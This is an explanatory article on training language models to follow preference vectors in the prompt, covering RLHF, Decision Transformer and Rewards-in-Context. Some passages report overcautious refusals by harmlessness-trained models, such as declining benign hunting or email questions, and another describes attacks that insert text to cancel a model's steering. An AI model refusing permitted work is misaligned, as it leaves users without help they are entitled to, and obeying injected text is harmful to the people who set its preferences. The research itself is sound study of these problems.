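# Preference vectors in the prompt for user-controlled reward trade-offs in language models

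## What does it mean to ask a language model for a mix of rewards?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers can train it further so that its answers score well on qualities they care about, such as helpfulness, brevity or the avoidance of harm. These qualities often conflict, and people disagree about which should take priority. Some models therefore accept a list of numbers in the prompt, called a preference vector, that sets how much each quality counts in the answer. The vector has very little effect unless developers have trained the model to use it, which they do with a variation on the standard method for turning a text predictor into an assistant.

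### The standard recipe and its single score

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on demonstrations, which are good answers that people have written to prompts. It raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this step to build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

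Next they collected comparisons. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people prefer. For each pair of responses, training tries to make this quantity (the loss) small:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the preferred response's score back above the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

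In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that without this penalty, the model over-optimises the reward and its text gets worse and less varied. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

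But that one number has to reflect everything the labelers wanted. If some labelers prefer long explanations and others prefer two sentences, the reward model fits whichever preference wins more often. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three users, two of whom prefer one answer while the third prefers another. A single reward learns the majority's order, so the third user gets the majority's answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues call this the Condorcet paradox, although that strictly requires majorities that form a cycle, and a two-to-one vote is enough to cause the problem here. Training fixes the compromise for every later user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

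### Two pairs of goals that conflict

Researchers most often study the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked each pair of responses separately on the two qualities. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The fuller, better organised answer ranks higher on helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher on harmlessness.

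Anthropic researchers met the same conflict during training and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A model can score very well on hostile prompts by replying that it can't answer. This takes little more than recognising harmful requests, which is easier to learn than being useful, and some of their models learned to refuse too much. The researchers partly fixed this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts in training, which set one balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for all users.

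People are more likely to disagree about ordinary requests than extreme ones, and a reward model trained for only one goal can handle these badly. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained some reward models only on the harmlessness half of a widely used preference dataset. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusal, these models chose the right response 98.7% of the time when refusing was correct, but only 5.8% of the time when answering was correct. In one example, the harmlessness model scored a refusal higher because it treated a request about email as a privacy violation.

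Of the test cases that at least one single-goal model got right, a reward model trained on both halves got only 62% right on safety tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combined model, since two models that disagree will together get most cases right, and all the models came from small families (GPT-2 and SmolLM2). The result is still a reason to keep the safety and helpfulness scores separate.

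The other running example is helpfulness against verbosity, two scores that rise together. Human and language-model judges sometimes prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality, so a model trained for helpfulness also learns to be verbose. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, a conventionally trained model summarised *Romeo and Juliet* in 869 characters, while their own model, given a prompt that penalised verbosity, used 140. Someone who wants a quick reminder of the plot wants high helpfulness and low verbosity, but ordinary training raises both.

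### Several scores and a weighted sum

To keep the scores separate, we can use one reward model per objective or one reward model with several outputs. Each response then gets a reward vector, which is a list of its scores on each objective. The table below gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for five answers to the question "How do I get rid of the wasps' nest in my loft?"

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at 0.9 / 0.1 | Sum at 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum at 0.2 / 0.8 |
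|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Full instructions, no warnings | 9 | 2 | **8.3** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B. Full instructions with protective gear and limits | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| C. Advice to call a pest controller, with reasons | 4 | 8 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| D. Refusal | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.5 | **8.2** |
| E. Vague instructions, no warnings | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The last three columns use preference weights: non-negative numbers, summing to one, that say how much each objective counts. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up is called linear scalarisation:

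R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wk·rk

With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, the bare instructions score highest. The careful instructions score highest with equal weights, and the refusal scores highest with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness.

Answer E is worse than B on both objectives, so no sensible user would choose it. The other four answers make up the table's Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where improving one objective means doing worse on another. To evaluate a whole model, researchers average its scores over many test prompts for each setting of the weights. Each setting gives one point, and the best points form the front.

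No choice of weights selects answer C, even though it is on the front, because B or D always has a higher sum. When the front bends inwards like this, weighted sums can reach only part of it. The result also depends on the scale of each reward. If every harmlessness score is multiplied by three, the answers themselves don't change, but equal weights now pick the refusal, which scores 15.5 against 14 for B. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only when the scores share a common scale. For this reason, *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a method that writes scores into the prompt, rescales each reward to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

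### Target, weight or direction

A user's number in the prompt can mean one of three things, and the methods are easy to confuse because the prompts look alike.

A target reward is a score the response should reach. Yang and colleagues append the targets to the question, each behind a short marker. With the markers replaced by plain words, a prompt would look like this:

`How do I get rid of a wasps' nest? helpful 1.5 harmless 0.3`

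The 1.5 asks for an answer one and a half standard deviations more helpful than the average in the training data.

A weight says how much an objective counts and leaves the level open. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into an English sentence ahead of the question:

`Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful.`

A preference direction says which way to go in the space of scores, and it may include negative numbers. In directional preference alignment, the method of Wang and colleagues, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) contains a line such as:

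`Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness*0.8 - verbosity*0.6`

The numbers form a vector of length one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

A user can set a target that no response can meet, whereas a weight or a direction always has some best available answer. For example, nothing in the wasp table scores 9 on both objectives. Wang and colleagues make this complaint about SteerLM, an earlier method with targets in the prompt. A user might request helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1 for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, but such a summary may not exist, and the model's behaviour is then unpredictable.

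A user could change the weights a lot and still get the same answer. For example, every helpfulness weight from about 0.34 to 0.71 in the table selects answer B. "80% harmless" means that harmlessness has 80% of the weight in the sum that training rewards, not that the answer is 80% harmless.

Weights and directions are similar, because a negative entry in a direction can be replaced by a positive weight on the reversed score. If brevity is defined as the negative of verbosity, the direction (0.8, −0.6) over helpfulness and verbosity ranks answers exactly as weights of 57% on helpfulness and 43% on brevity would. The minus sign is mostly a convenience. It lets the user favor short answers without redefining the verbosity score, which a non-negative weight on verbosity could not do. Some systems also combine weights with targets. In Rewards-in-Context, the user states weights, and a formula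 converts them to targets before they enter the prompt.

### One training run per mix

Given a reward vector and a set of weights, the obvious way to get a model for that mix is to run ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum of the rewards. This method, called multi-objective RLHF, produces one model per mix. A user who wants 70/30 and a user who wants 60/40 need different models, each with its own training run and parameters.

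Lee and colleagues compared methods on helpfulness and harmlessness at eleven mixes, from 0/100 to 100/0 in steps of ten. Multi-objective RLHF needed a separate training run for each mix, for a total of 101.94 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Lee and colleagues trained a single model that takes the weights from the prompt, which required 8.95 GPU hours. The multi-objective RLHF runs averaged about 9.3 hours each, so almost all of the saving comes from training one model instead of eleven.

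In an earlier setup that needed much more compute, Yang and colleagues used 1,477.1 GPU hours to cover only five mixes, compared with 54 to 153 for one Rewards-in-Context model, depending on how many extra rounds of training it received. Both comparisons come from teams proposing a method that uses less compute, and hours per run differ about thirtyfold between them, so the absolute numbers are not very informative. It is harder to dispute that total training time multiplies with the number of mixes when each mix needs its own run.

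The number of mixes grows quickly with the number of objectives. With three objectives, steps of ten per cent give 66 mixes. Yang and colleagues trained their multi-objective baseline for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at only one mix, one third each, because of the computation required. RLHF is also unstable even with one reward and, according to Zhou and colleagues, more so with rewards that conflict. Their alternative drops the reinforcement learning and uses about a third of the computation, but it still trains a separate model for every mix.

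The aim is one model that covers all the mixes and takes the user's choice as input at inference time, when it generates the answer. Such a model is preference-conditioned, and supplying the numbers as text or tokens in its input is called prompt conditioning. Lee and colleagues found that instructions such as "be 80% harmless" barely changed the answers of a base model that had not been trained to follow them. The model they trained to follow such instructions covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives it had not trained on.

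The trained model's answer to "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" changed with the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed game from ducks to bears. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it apologised and declined to answer, although hunting is a legal pastime in many places. The harmlessness score evidently favours refusal even for this question, and a user who puts all the weight on harmlessness gets the kind of answer that score favours.

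## Where did the idea of prompting a model with a desired reward come from?

The idea comes from reinforcement learning research on game-playing agents and simulated robots. Such an agent observes a state (its current situation), takes an action, receives a reward and repeats this until the episode ends. The total reward it collects from a given moment to the end is its return. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate which actions lead to the highest average return and make those actions more likely. In 2019, two groups tried a simpler approach, giving the agent the return as an input and training it to produce the action that had led to that return.

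### Rewards as commands

Return-conditioned training starts from recorded episodes, good and bad. The developer labels each action with the return that followed it, then trains a network by supervised learning to predict the action from the state and the label. At test time the user enters a high return as the label, and the network produces the kind of action that came before high returns in the recordings.

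The idea's best-known name, upside-down reinforcement learning, comes from *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019). Standard methods predict rewards from actions, whereas this one takes a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action. Any stretch of an episode is an example of how to earn the reward it earned in the time it took, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples.

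Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm and explained it with a toy problem. From the start, the agent can go left, which gives a reward of 2 but leads to a place where the only move gives −1, or go right, which gives 1 and ends the episode. A request for 2 in one step should produce "left", and a request for 1 in one step should produce "right". A request for 1 in two steps should produce "left" again, because 2 − 1 = 1. The network learns a table of these requests and actions and interpolates between its entries, without estimating which action is better.

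Srivastava and colleagues' agent begins with random actions, trains on the results, and is then told to achieve a return at or a little above the average of its best episodes. The new episodes go into the training data for the next round. The researchers kept only the best episodes in memory, and they note that by the end of training the agent may not reliably obey a request for a low return. That hardly matters for an agent that only has to score well, but a language model whose user wants low verbosity needs training data that include the low settings too.

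Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) reached the same method independently in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They argued that a mediocre episode is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return, so a developer without expert recordings can still use supervised learning. They acknowledged that their results fell significantly short of the best reinforcement learning algorithms. The method worked substantially better when they multiplied the target into each intermediate layer of the network, which keeps the network from ignoring it. A number in a text prompt enters the model like any other text, without this safeguard.

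### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, moved the method to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They wrote each episode as a repeating sequence of return still to come, state and action. The model learns to predict the actions much as a language model predicts words. At test time the user sets the first return, and the program subtracts each reward after the agent receives it, so a request for 100 becomes a request for 90 once the agent has earned 10. Chen and colleagues describe the desired return as "acting as a prompt for generation".

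The model learned from recordings alone, and its results were mixed but good for such a simple method. It was tested on four Atari games, with scores scaled so that 100 matches a professional player. It scored 267.5 on Breakout, against 211.1 for conservative Q-learning, a strong standard method, but 15.4 on Qbert, against 104.2.

Chen and colleagues also varied the requested return, and those results are more relevant to prompting. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and nearly identical on Pong and two simulated robots. On the game Seaquest, when they requested a return higher than any in the recordings, the model's return was also higher than any recorded, though they say only that the model can sometimes extrapolate like this.

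Chen and colleagues tested whether asking for a high return does more than copy the best episodes by comparing Decision Transformer with a plain imitator trained on the top tenth of the data. With plentiful recordings of simulated robots, the imitator did as well, averaging 56.7 against Decision Transformer's 56.1. With scarce data it did far worse, for example scoring 28.5 against 267.5 on Breakout. Conditioning on return seems to help when good examples are few, because the model also learns from the poor ones. It also lets the user change the requested return, which the imitator does not.

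### Asking for several returns at once

Schmidhuber's rewards were already vectors, with separate entries for things such as pain, time and energy. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) built a method around vector rewards, using a single network that takes the state, a desired return for each objective, and the number of steps in which to reach those returns. Training labels every recorded action with the vector of returns that followed.

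Earlier multi-objective agents had also used one network for many trade-offs, but they conditioned it on preference weights and assumed a weighted sum. No weighting could select answer C in the wasp example, but a user can request C's scores with a target vector of helpfulness 4 and harmlessness 8.

The user then has to know which vectors are possible. Reymond and colleagues show the decision maker the whole front and let them choose a point on it. This works for a single problem, such as running a particular hydroelectric dam, but each question to a language model has its own front, which nobody can inspect before typing a target.

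*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applied the same network to epidemic policy, subtracting each step's reward vector from the requested one. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) extended Decision Transformer to several objectives and introduced D4MORL, a dataset for testing such agents. For each environment, D4MORL has 50,000 episodes from expert agents and 50,000 from amateur ones under each of three preference distributions. Varying both the agents' skill and the preferences is sensible because a return-conditioned model has to learn its trade-offs from the recorded episodes.

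### The gamble

None of the early work established when the method should succeed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, supplied the theory. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, they show, the trained model picks action a in state s, given a requested return g, with probability

p(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

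β(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took action a in state s, P(g | s, a) is how often the return g followed that action, and P(g | s) is how often g followed state s across all actions. The formula gives higher probability to actions that often came before the requested return, which may not be the actions with the highest average return.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 5. Action B gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1. The agent in the recorded data chose each action half the time, and the user asks for a reward of 10.

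- For A, the formula gives 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0.
- For B, it gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

The model always picks B and earns 1 on average, when it could have earned 5 every time. It would still pick B even if the recorded agent had chosen A 99 times in 100, because every return of 10 would still have come from B.

In this gamble the user can avoid the problem by asking for 5, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a case where no request works. In a version with convenient numbers, a good action returns 1 nine times in ten and a bad action returns 1 one time in ten, but the recorded agent took the good action only one time in ten and the bad action the other nine. If the user asks for 1, both products in the formula are 0.09, so the model chooses each action equally often and averages 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the user asks for 0, the only other return on record, the model nearly always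 takes the bad action.

Their main theorem limits how far the result can fall short of the request:

requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and H is the number of steps. The determinism condition is in ε, the chance that an action's outcome departs from a fixed rule. The coverage condition is in α, the share of recorded episodes that reached exactly the requested return. (The theorem also requires the program to lower the target by each reward received, as Decision Transformer does.)

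If ε is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the model achieves the requested return on average, provided that some recordings reached that return. For the gamble, rescaled so that a payoff of 10 counts as 1, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1, so the right-hand side is 2.2. The actual shortfall is 0.9, but the theorem gives no useful limit here because no shortfall could exceed 1.

Poor data coverage can make the method fail even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a plane with a goal in the middle. The reward was +1 inside the goal and −1 in a ring around it, and the training data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so hardly any had a positive total reward. The return-conditioned models never learned to get a positive return. When the reward rose smoothly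 towards the goal, they did well, although a standard method still did better.

A related weakness is that return-conditioned training can't in general join the good parts of different episodes. For example, if the recorded episodes that reach a junction from the south always take the wrong road, while those from the north take the correct one, a planner would combine the two for a traveller from the south. Return-conditioned training labels whole episodes, and the data contains no successful episode from the south. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls this problem, known as trajectory stitching, "the central limitation" of the Decision Transformer family.

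### What carries over to a single answer

Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied control tasks, but a language model answering one question is the one-step case of their setting. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the reward model's score is the return.

A reward model's score is a fixed function of prompt and response, so ε is zero and the gamble can't arise. The language model may give different answers to the same prompt, but that is variation in the choice of action, and each answer's score stays the same. The prompts may vary at random, which the theorem allows. Stitching isn't an issue either when the whole response counts as one action, because there are no later steps to join on.

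Coverage doesn't drop out. For real training runs, with finite data and an imperfect fit, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a second limit. With a single step it reduces to

loss from imperfect training ≤ √(2L) / α

where L is the remaining prediction error. If a tenth of the recorded answers have the requested score, the limit multiplies the error term by 10. If one answer in a thousand has it, the multiplier is 1,000. And α is the worst case over prompts. Preference datasets typically have two responses per prompt, so the examples of a high score for this exact question usually don't exist, and the model has to generalise from other questions.

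High-scoring answers are rarer with several objectives, because one answer must reach all the targets. If a tenth of answers score high on helpfulness, a tenth score high on harmlessness, and the two scores are unrelated, one answer in a hundred scores high on both. If the objectives conflict, even fewer do. Yang and colleagues plotted the two scores for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and found them clustered in the middle, with few answers near the Pareto front, which is why Rewards-in-Context adds rounds of training on newly generated answers.

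Luck affects the label again when the label is a raw human rating. For example, every rater might give answer A 3 out of 5, while one rater in ten gives answer B a 5 and the rest give it a 1. If the dataset keeps one rating per answer, every 5 comes from an answer like B, so a model trained on those labels will respond to a request for a 5 with an answer that most people dislike.

Schmidhuber anticipated this and proposed labelling actions with their expected reward, estimated from repeated outcomes. Averaging several raters' scores gives such an estimate, and a reward model trained to predict ratings gives roughly the same thing. It would score answers like B near their average of 1.4.

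If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, though, it does so every time, and the answers with the highest labels will include many that it overrated. Asking for a very high score then partly means asking for answers like these. The theorem doesn't prevent this, since it guarantees only the score.

Luck again affects the score in longer conversations. If the score is the user's satisfaction at the end, it depends on what the user happens to write along the way, so an answer that led to a happy user once may not do so again.

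### The move into language

Researchers had steered text generation with labels before return-conditioned training. CTRL, a 2019 language model, used control codes based on where the text came from, such as its web address or Reddit forum. Return-conditioned training made the label a measure of quality.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses reward tokens to remove unwanted behaviour from a language model, such as toxic or repetitive text. The method samples text from the model, scores it, and sorts the samples into equal-sized groups from worst to best. Each group gets its own reward token, which goes in front of the text. The model then trains on all the groups with the ordinary language-modelling loss, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The method prompts the model with the best group's token to generate the next round of samples, and the cycle repeats.

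Ranking in this way avoids much of the coverage problem because the best of five equal groups always holds a fifth of the samples, whatever their scores. The user can ask for the best group but nothing better, and that group's scores rise only as the model's own samples improve.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced the labels earlier, during pretraining. They scored segments of the pretraining text and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. At inference time, they put the "good" marker in the prompt. The resulting models produced undesirable text up to ten times less often than ordinarily pretrained ones, including under adversarial prompts, and did about as well on other tasks.

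A simple identity explains why a marker helps. Let f be some property of a text that affects how it continues, such as its source or its quality. An ordinary language model has to guess f from the words so far:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

where the sum runs over the possible values of f. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. A few sentences in the style of Reddit shift the guess, and the continuation shifts with it. When the marker supplies f, the second factor disappears, and the writer of the preceding text loses that influence.

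Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) then brought Decision Transformer's numerical target to assistant models, in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They scored existing responses with a reward model, put each score in the prompt, and fine-tuned the model to produce the response. The score covers the whole response, so the target stays fixed, whereas in a game each reward is subtracted from the target as it is earned. In their tests this did better than training only on the highest-scoring responses. Yang and colleagues credit this work and Decision Transformer as the basis of Rewards-in-Context, which puts several scores in the prompt.

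### Conditional pretraining against plain prompting

All these methods put the label in the same stream of tokens as the text, where later text can counteract it. Castillo and colleagues asked whether labels would keep their effect better if they had a separate input. Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has about 3 billion parameters and conditions on features of the text instead of reward scores. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret, and merged them into 844 units. During pretraining, a second network takes as input which units are present or absent in the coming segment and passes this information to the main model, but no information flows back from the text into the second network.

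They tested steering on 100 concepts from AxBench, a public benchmark, and had a language model judge how strongly each answer expressed the concept. Steering MANCELLE-3B had a stronger effect than putting a plain instruction in the prompt of Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size fine-tuned on the same ordinary conversations. It only matched plain prompting of two better-trained small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, and MANCELLE-3B's answers were worse overall than theirs.

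Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned two further versions of Pythia to follow steering signals in the prompt, and these offer the most useful comparison for preference numbers. One version received an instruction in words. The other received a list of units with a level for each, a format modelled on SteerLM and close to a preference vector. On unattacked prompts, the version with instructions in words steered more strongly than MANCELLE-3B, which receives its steering signal through a separate channel, although Castillo and colleagues say the comparison favours the version with words. The version with levels steered less strongly than MANCELLE-3B.

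The separate channel did better under attack. An automated search added text to the user's instruction to cancel the steering while keeping the answer fluent. The table shows how much of the original steering remained.

| Method | Model | Steering left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction in the prompt | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26% |
| Plain instruction in the prompt | SmolLM3-3B | 19% |
| Instruction in the prompt, after training to follow it | Pythia-2.8B | 85% |
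| Units with levels in the prompt, after training to follow them | Pythia-2.8B | 73% |
| Separate channel from pretraining | MANCELLE-3B | 92% |

Training the model to follow its prompt closes most of the gap in this test, but less of it under a stronger attack that uses access to the model's parameters to optimise the added input directly. Under that attack, the two trained versions of Pythia kept 33% to 42% of their steering and MANCELLE-3B kept 81%. An attack that could also write into MANCELLE-3B's internal layers removed most of its steering. These attacks are unlikely to be a problem for someone who sets their own preference numbers and types their own question. They are more relevant when a developer sets the numbers, or when the prompt includes documents that other people wrote.

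Conditional pretraining also takes a lot of computation to set up. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a run without repeated data would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. They instead repeated a smaller dataset almost ten times, and they attribute their slightly lower scores than Pythia's on most standard benchmarks to this repetition. Adding a new signal later requires repeating the pretraining, so they used a vocabulary of hundreds of units. With fine-tuning methods, a new objective requires a new reward model and another fine-tuning run.

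## How does Rewards-in-Context teach a model to aim at target scores?

Rewards-in-Context extends Hu and colleagues' method from one score to several. Yang and colleagues published it in February 2024 and ran their main experiments on Llama-2 7B, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters. The model trains without reinforcement learning, first on existing answers labelled with their scores and then on answers it has written itself.

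### Training on answers with their scores attached

Yang and colleagues call the first stage offline, because it uses only data that already exists. For their assistant task this was Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, with about 160,000 prompts and responses. Each response goes through the same steps:

1. Every reward model scores the response.
2. A program rescales the scores on each objective so that they average 0 over the dataset, with a standard deviation of 1.
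3. It rounds the scores to one decimal place and appends them to the prompt, each behind its marker.
4. The language model trains to produce the response from the prompt and the scores.

The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning, with the scores added to what the model reads:

loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt, r1, …, rN, earlier tokens)

Suppose the five answers about the wasps' nest were the whole dataset. Their helpfulness scores average 5.2 with a standard deviation of about 2.7, and their harmlessness scores average 6 with a standard deviation of about 3.0. After rescaling, the training examples look like this:

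| What the model reads after the question | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| `helpful 1.4 harmless -1.3` | A. Full instructions, no warnings |
| `helpful 0.7 harmless 0.3` | B. Full instructions with protective gear and limits |
| `helpful -0.4 harmless 0.7` | C. Advice to call a pest controller, with reasons |
| `helpful -1.5 harmless 1.3` | D. Refusal |
| `helpful -0.1 harmless -1.0` | E. Vague instructions, no warnings |

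The team kept every example at this stage, because even answer E is a correct example of an answer with its low scores. The offline stage ran for 20,000 steps of eight examples each, about one pass through the assistant data.

Yang and colleagues first tested the idea with a single reward. The model's answers to test prompts scored higher when higher scores were requested.

### Adding new answers near the front

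The online stage makes up for the shortage of answers near the front by having the model write more of them.

The program draws 20,000 prompts at random from the training set and adds target scores to each: the maximum for every objective except one, and a random score for that one. The fine-tuned model answers the prompts, and the reward models score its answers.

The new training example is labeled with the scores the answer actually received. If the program requested 4.0 for helpfulness and 1.7 for harmlessness, and the answer scored 1.2 and 0.9, the label is 1.2 and 0.9. The labels are therefore accurate even when the request was impossible, and the high request serves only to draw out better answers than the model would otherwise write.

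Yang and colleagues then filter the answers using what they call multi-objective rejection sampling. For each objective, they set a threshold at the 0.7-quantile, the score that 70% of answers fall below. They keep an answer if it passes the threshold on at least one objective. If two objectives are unrelated, about half the answers survive, since 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

This rule favors lopsided answers over balanced ones. With normally distributed scores, the threshold is about 0.52, so the rule discards an answer that scores 0.5 on both objectives but keeps one that scores 0.6 on harmlessness and −3 on helpfulness. A user who weights the objectives equally would much prefer the first answer.

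The team then fine-tuned the model for 4,000 more steps at a much lower learning rate, using the surviving answers and half as many original examples that passed the same filter. They ran this cycle twice for one pair of assistant rewards (harmlessness and helpfulness) and one pair of summary rewards. For their other tasks they used only the offline stage, which they judged sufficient.

They also tested the method with parts removed. Offline training alone gave a considerable Pareto front, and the online stage pushed it further out. Most of that gain came from simply training on the new answers. The filter added a little, so its bias towards lopsided answers probably did little harm. Leaving out the original examples made no significant difference.

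### From weights to target scores

Users of Rewards-in-Context state weights, and the model needs scores. The simplest conversion takes each objective's range of scores and goes up it in proportion to the weight:

target = min + w × (max − min)

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and both rewards ranging from −2 to 2, a linear mapping gives targets of 1.2 and −1.2. Yang and colleagues found that this mapping usually falls short of the Pareto front, so they derived a different one from a small optimisation problem.

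Let z be a target's position in its range, with 0 for the minimum and 1 for the maximum. The user wants the largest weighted sum of positions, subject to a limit:

maximise w1·z1 + … + wN·zN, subject to z1^p + … + zN^p ≤ 1

Without the limit, the best choice would always be the maximum on everything. The limit stands in for the conflict between objectives, and p sets how severe that conflict is. For two objectives and p = 2, the permitted positions fill a quarter circle. When p is close to 1 they fill a triangle, and a gain on one objective costs about as much on the other. As p grows, the boundary bulges towards the corner where both objectives are at their maximum. (The full version also scales each objective by a factor λ of at least 1 and gives the higher position to the objective with the higher weight.)

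Raising z by a small amount gains w in the weighted sum and uses up p·z^(p−1) of the limit. At the best point the ratio of gain to use is the same for every objective, because otherwise the user could do better by moving some of the allowance from one to another. So z^(p−1) is proportional to w, and z is proportional to w^(1/(p−1)). Scaling the positions until they just meet the limit gives

z_i = w_i^(1/(p−1)) ÷ (Σ w_j^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p)

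For p = 2, each target's position within its reward range is its weight divided by the length of the weight vector. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, that length is √(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.825, so the positions are 0.970 and 0.243. On a range from −2 to 2, the targets are 1.88 and −1.03.

When p goes to infinity, the exponent 1/(p−1) goes to zero and every position becomes 1. The formula then requests the maximum on every objective, whatever the weights, which is useless for a method meant to respond to them. Yang and colleagues repaired this by letting the factors λ depend on the weights:

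- An objective with a weight of at least 1/N gets its maximum.
- An objective with a smaller weight gets the position N × w.

With two objectives, a weight of 0.8 gives the maximum score, 2.0, and a weight of 0.2 gives position 0.4, a score of −0.4. The team describes this version as approximate, and it is better understood as a rule of thumb inspired by the theorem. They used it for their main experiments because it is simple.

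The table shows the targets from all three mappings on a range from −2 to 2.

| Weights | Linear | p = 2 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 2.0, −2.0 | 2.0, −2.0 | 2.0, −2.0 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.2, −1.2 | 1.88, −1.03 | 2.0, −0.4 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.83, 0.83 | 2.0, 2.0 |

The bottom row suggests why the linear mapping did worse. The mapping's two targets always add up to the same total, which makes sense only if every gain in helpfulness brings an equal loss in harmlessness. At equal weights, both targets are 0.0. Because the scores are standardised, 0.0 is the average of the training data, including the bad answers, so a model that hits both targets will write a mediocre answer.

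In the tests, p = 2 and p = infinity both beat the linear mapping and gave very similar results. This is a little surprising, because the target scores they set at equal weights are far apart. Perhaps any sufficiently high target leads the model to produce its best response, in which case the exact value of p hardly matters.

The mapping also needs a minimum and a maximum for each reward. The dataset's own extremes could be outliers, so Yang and colleagues drew 50,000 numbers from a normal distribution and used the smallest and largest, usually about −4 and 4. With that range, if a user weights both objectives equally, the prompt asks the model for a score of 4.0 on each.

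### Tests on Llama-2 7B

The team generated answers to 2,000 test prompts at each setting of the weights and averaged the scores. They compared the resulting curves with those of two baselines, multi-objective RLHF at five mixes and merged specialists. The merged-specialists method trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the weights.

On the assistant task, Rewards-in-Context had the outermost trade-off curve for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humour against helpfulness. Its lead was larger on the second task, which was to summarise Reddit posts in one sentence, with human preference and faithfulness to the post as the objectives. Zhou and colleagues' method, which also avoids reinforcement learning, worked on the assistant task but failed to align the two summary objectives.

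Supervised training surprisingly beat multi-objective RLHF, even though the latter directly optimises the weighted sum that the user's weights describe. For the summaries, Yang and colleagues suggest that this happened because Llama-2 was already faithful before fine-tuning, and supervised fine-tuning on preferred summaries made it less so. Both baselines started from that fine-tuned model, whereas Rewards-in-Context started from the original one and could recover its faithfulness when the prompt requested it. This explanation is plausible, but it means that part of the lead comes from the starting model.

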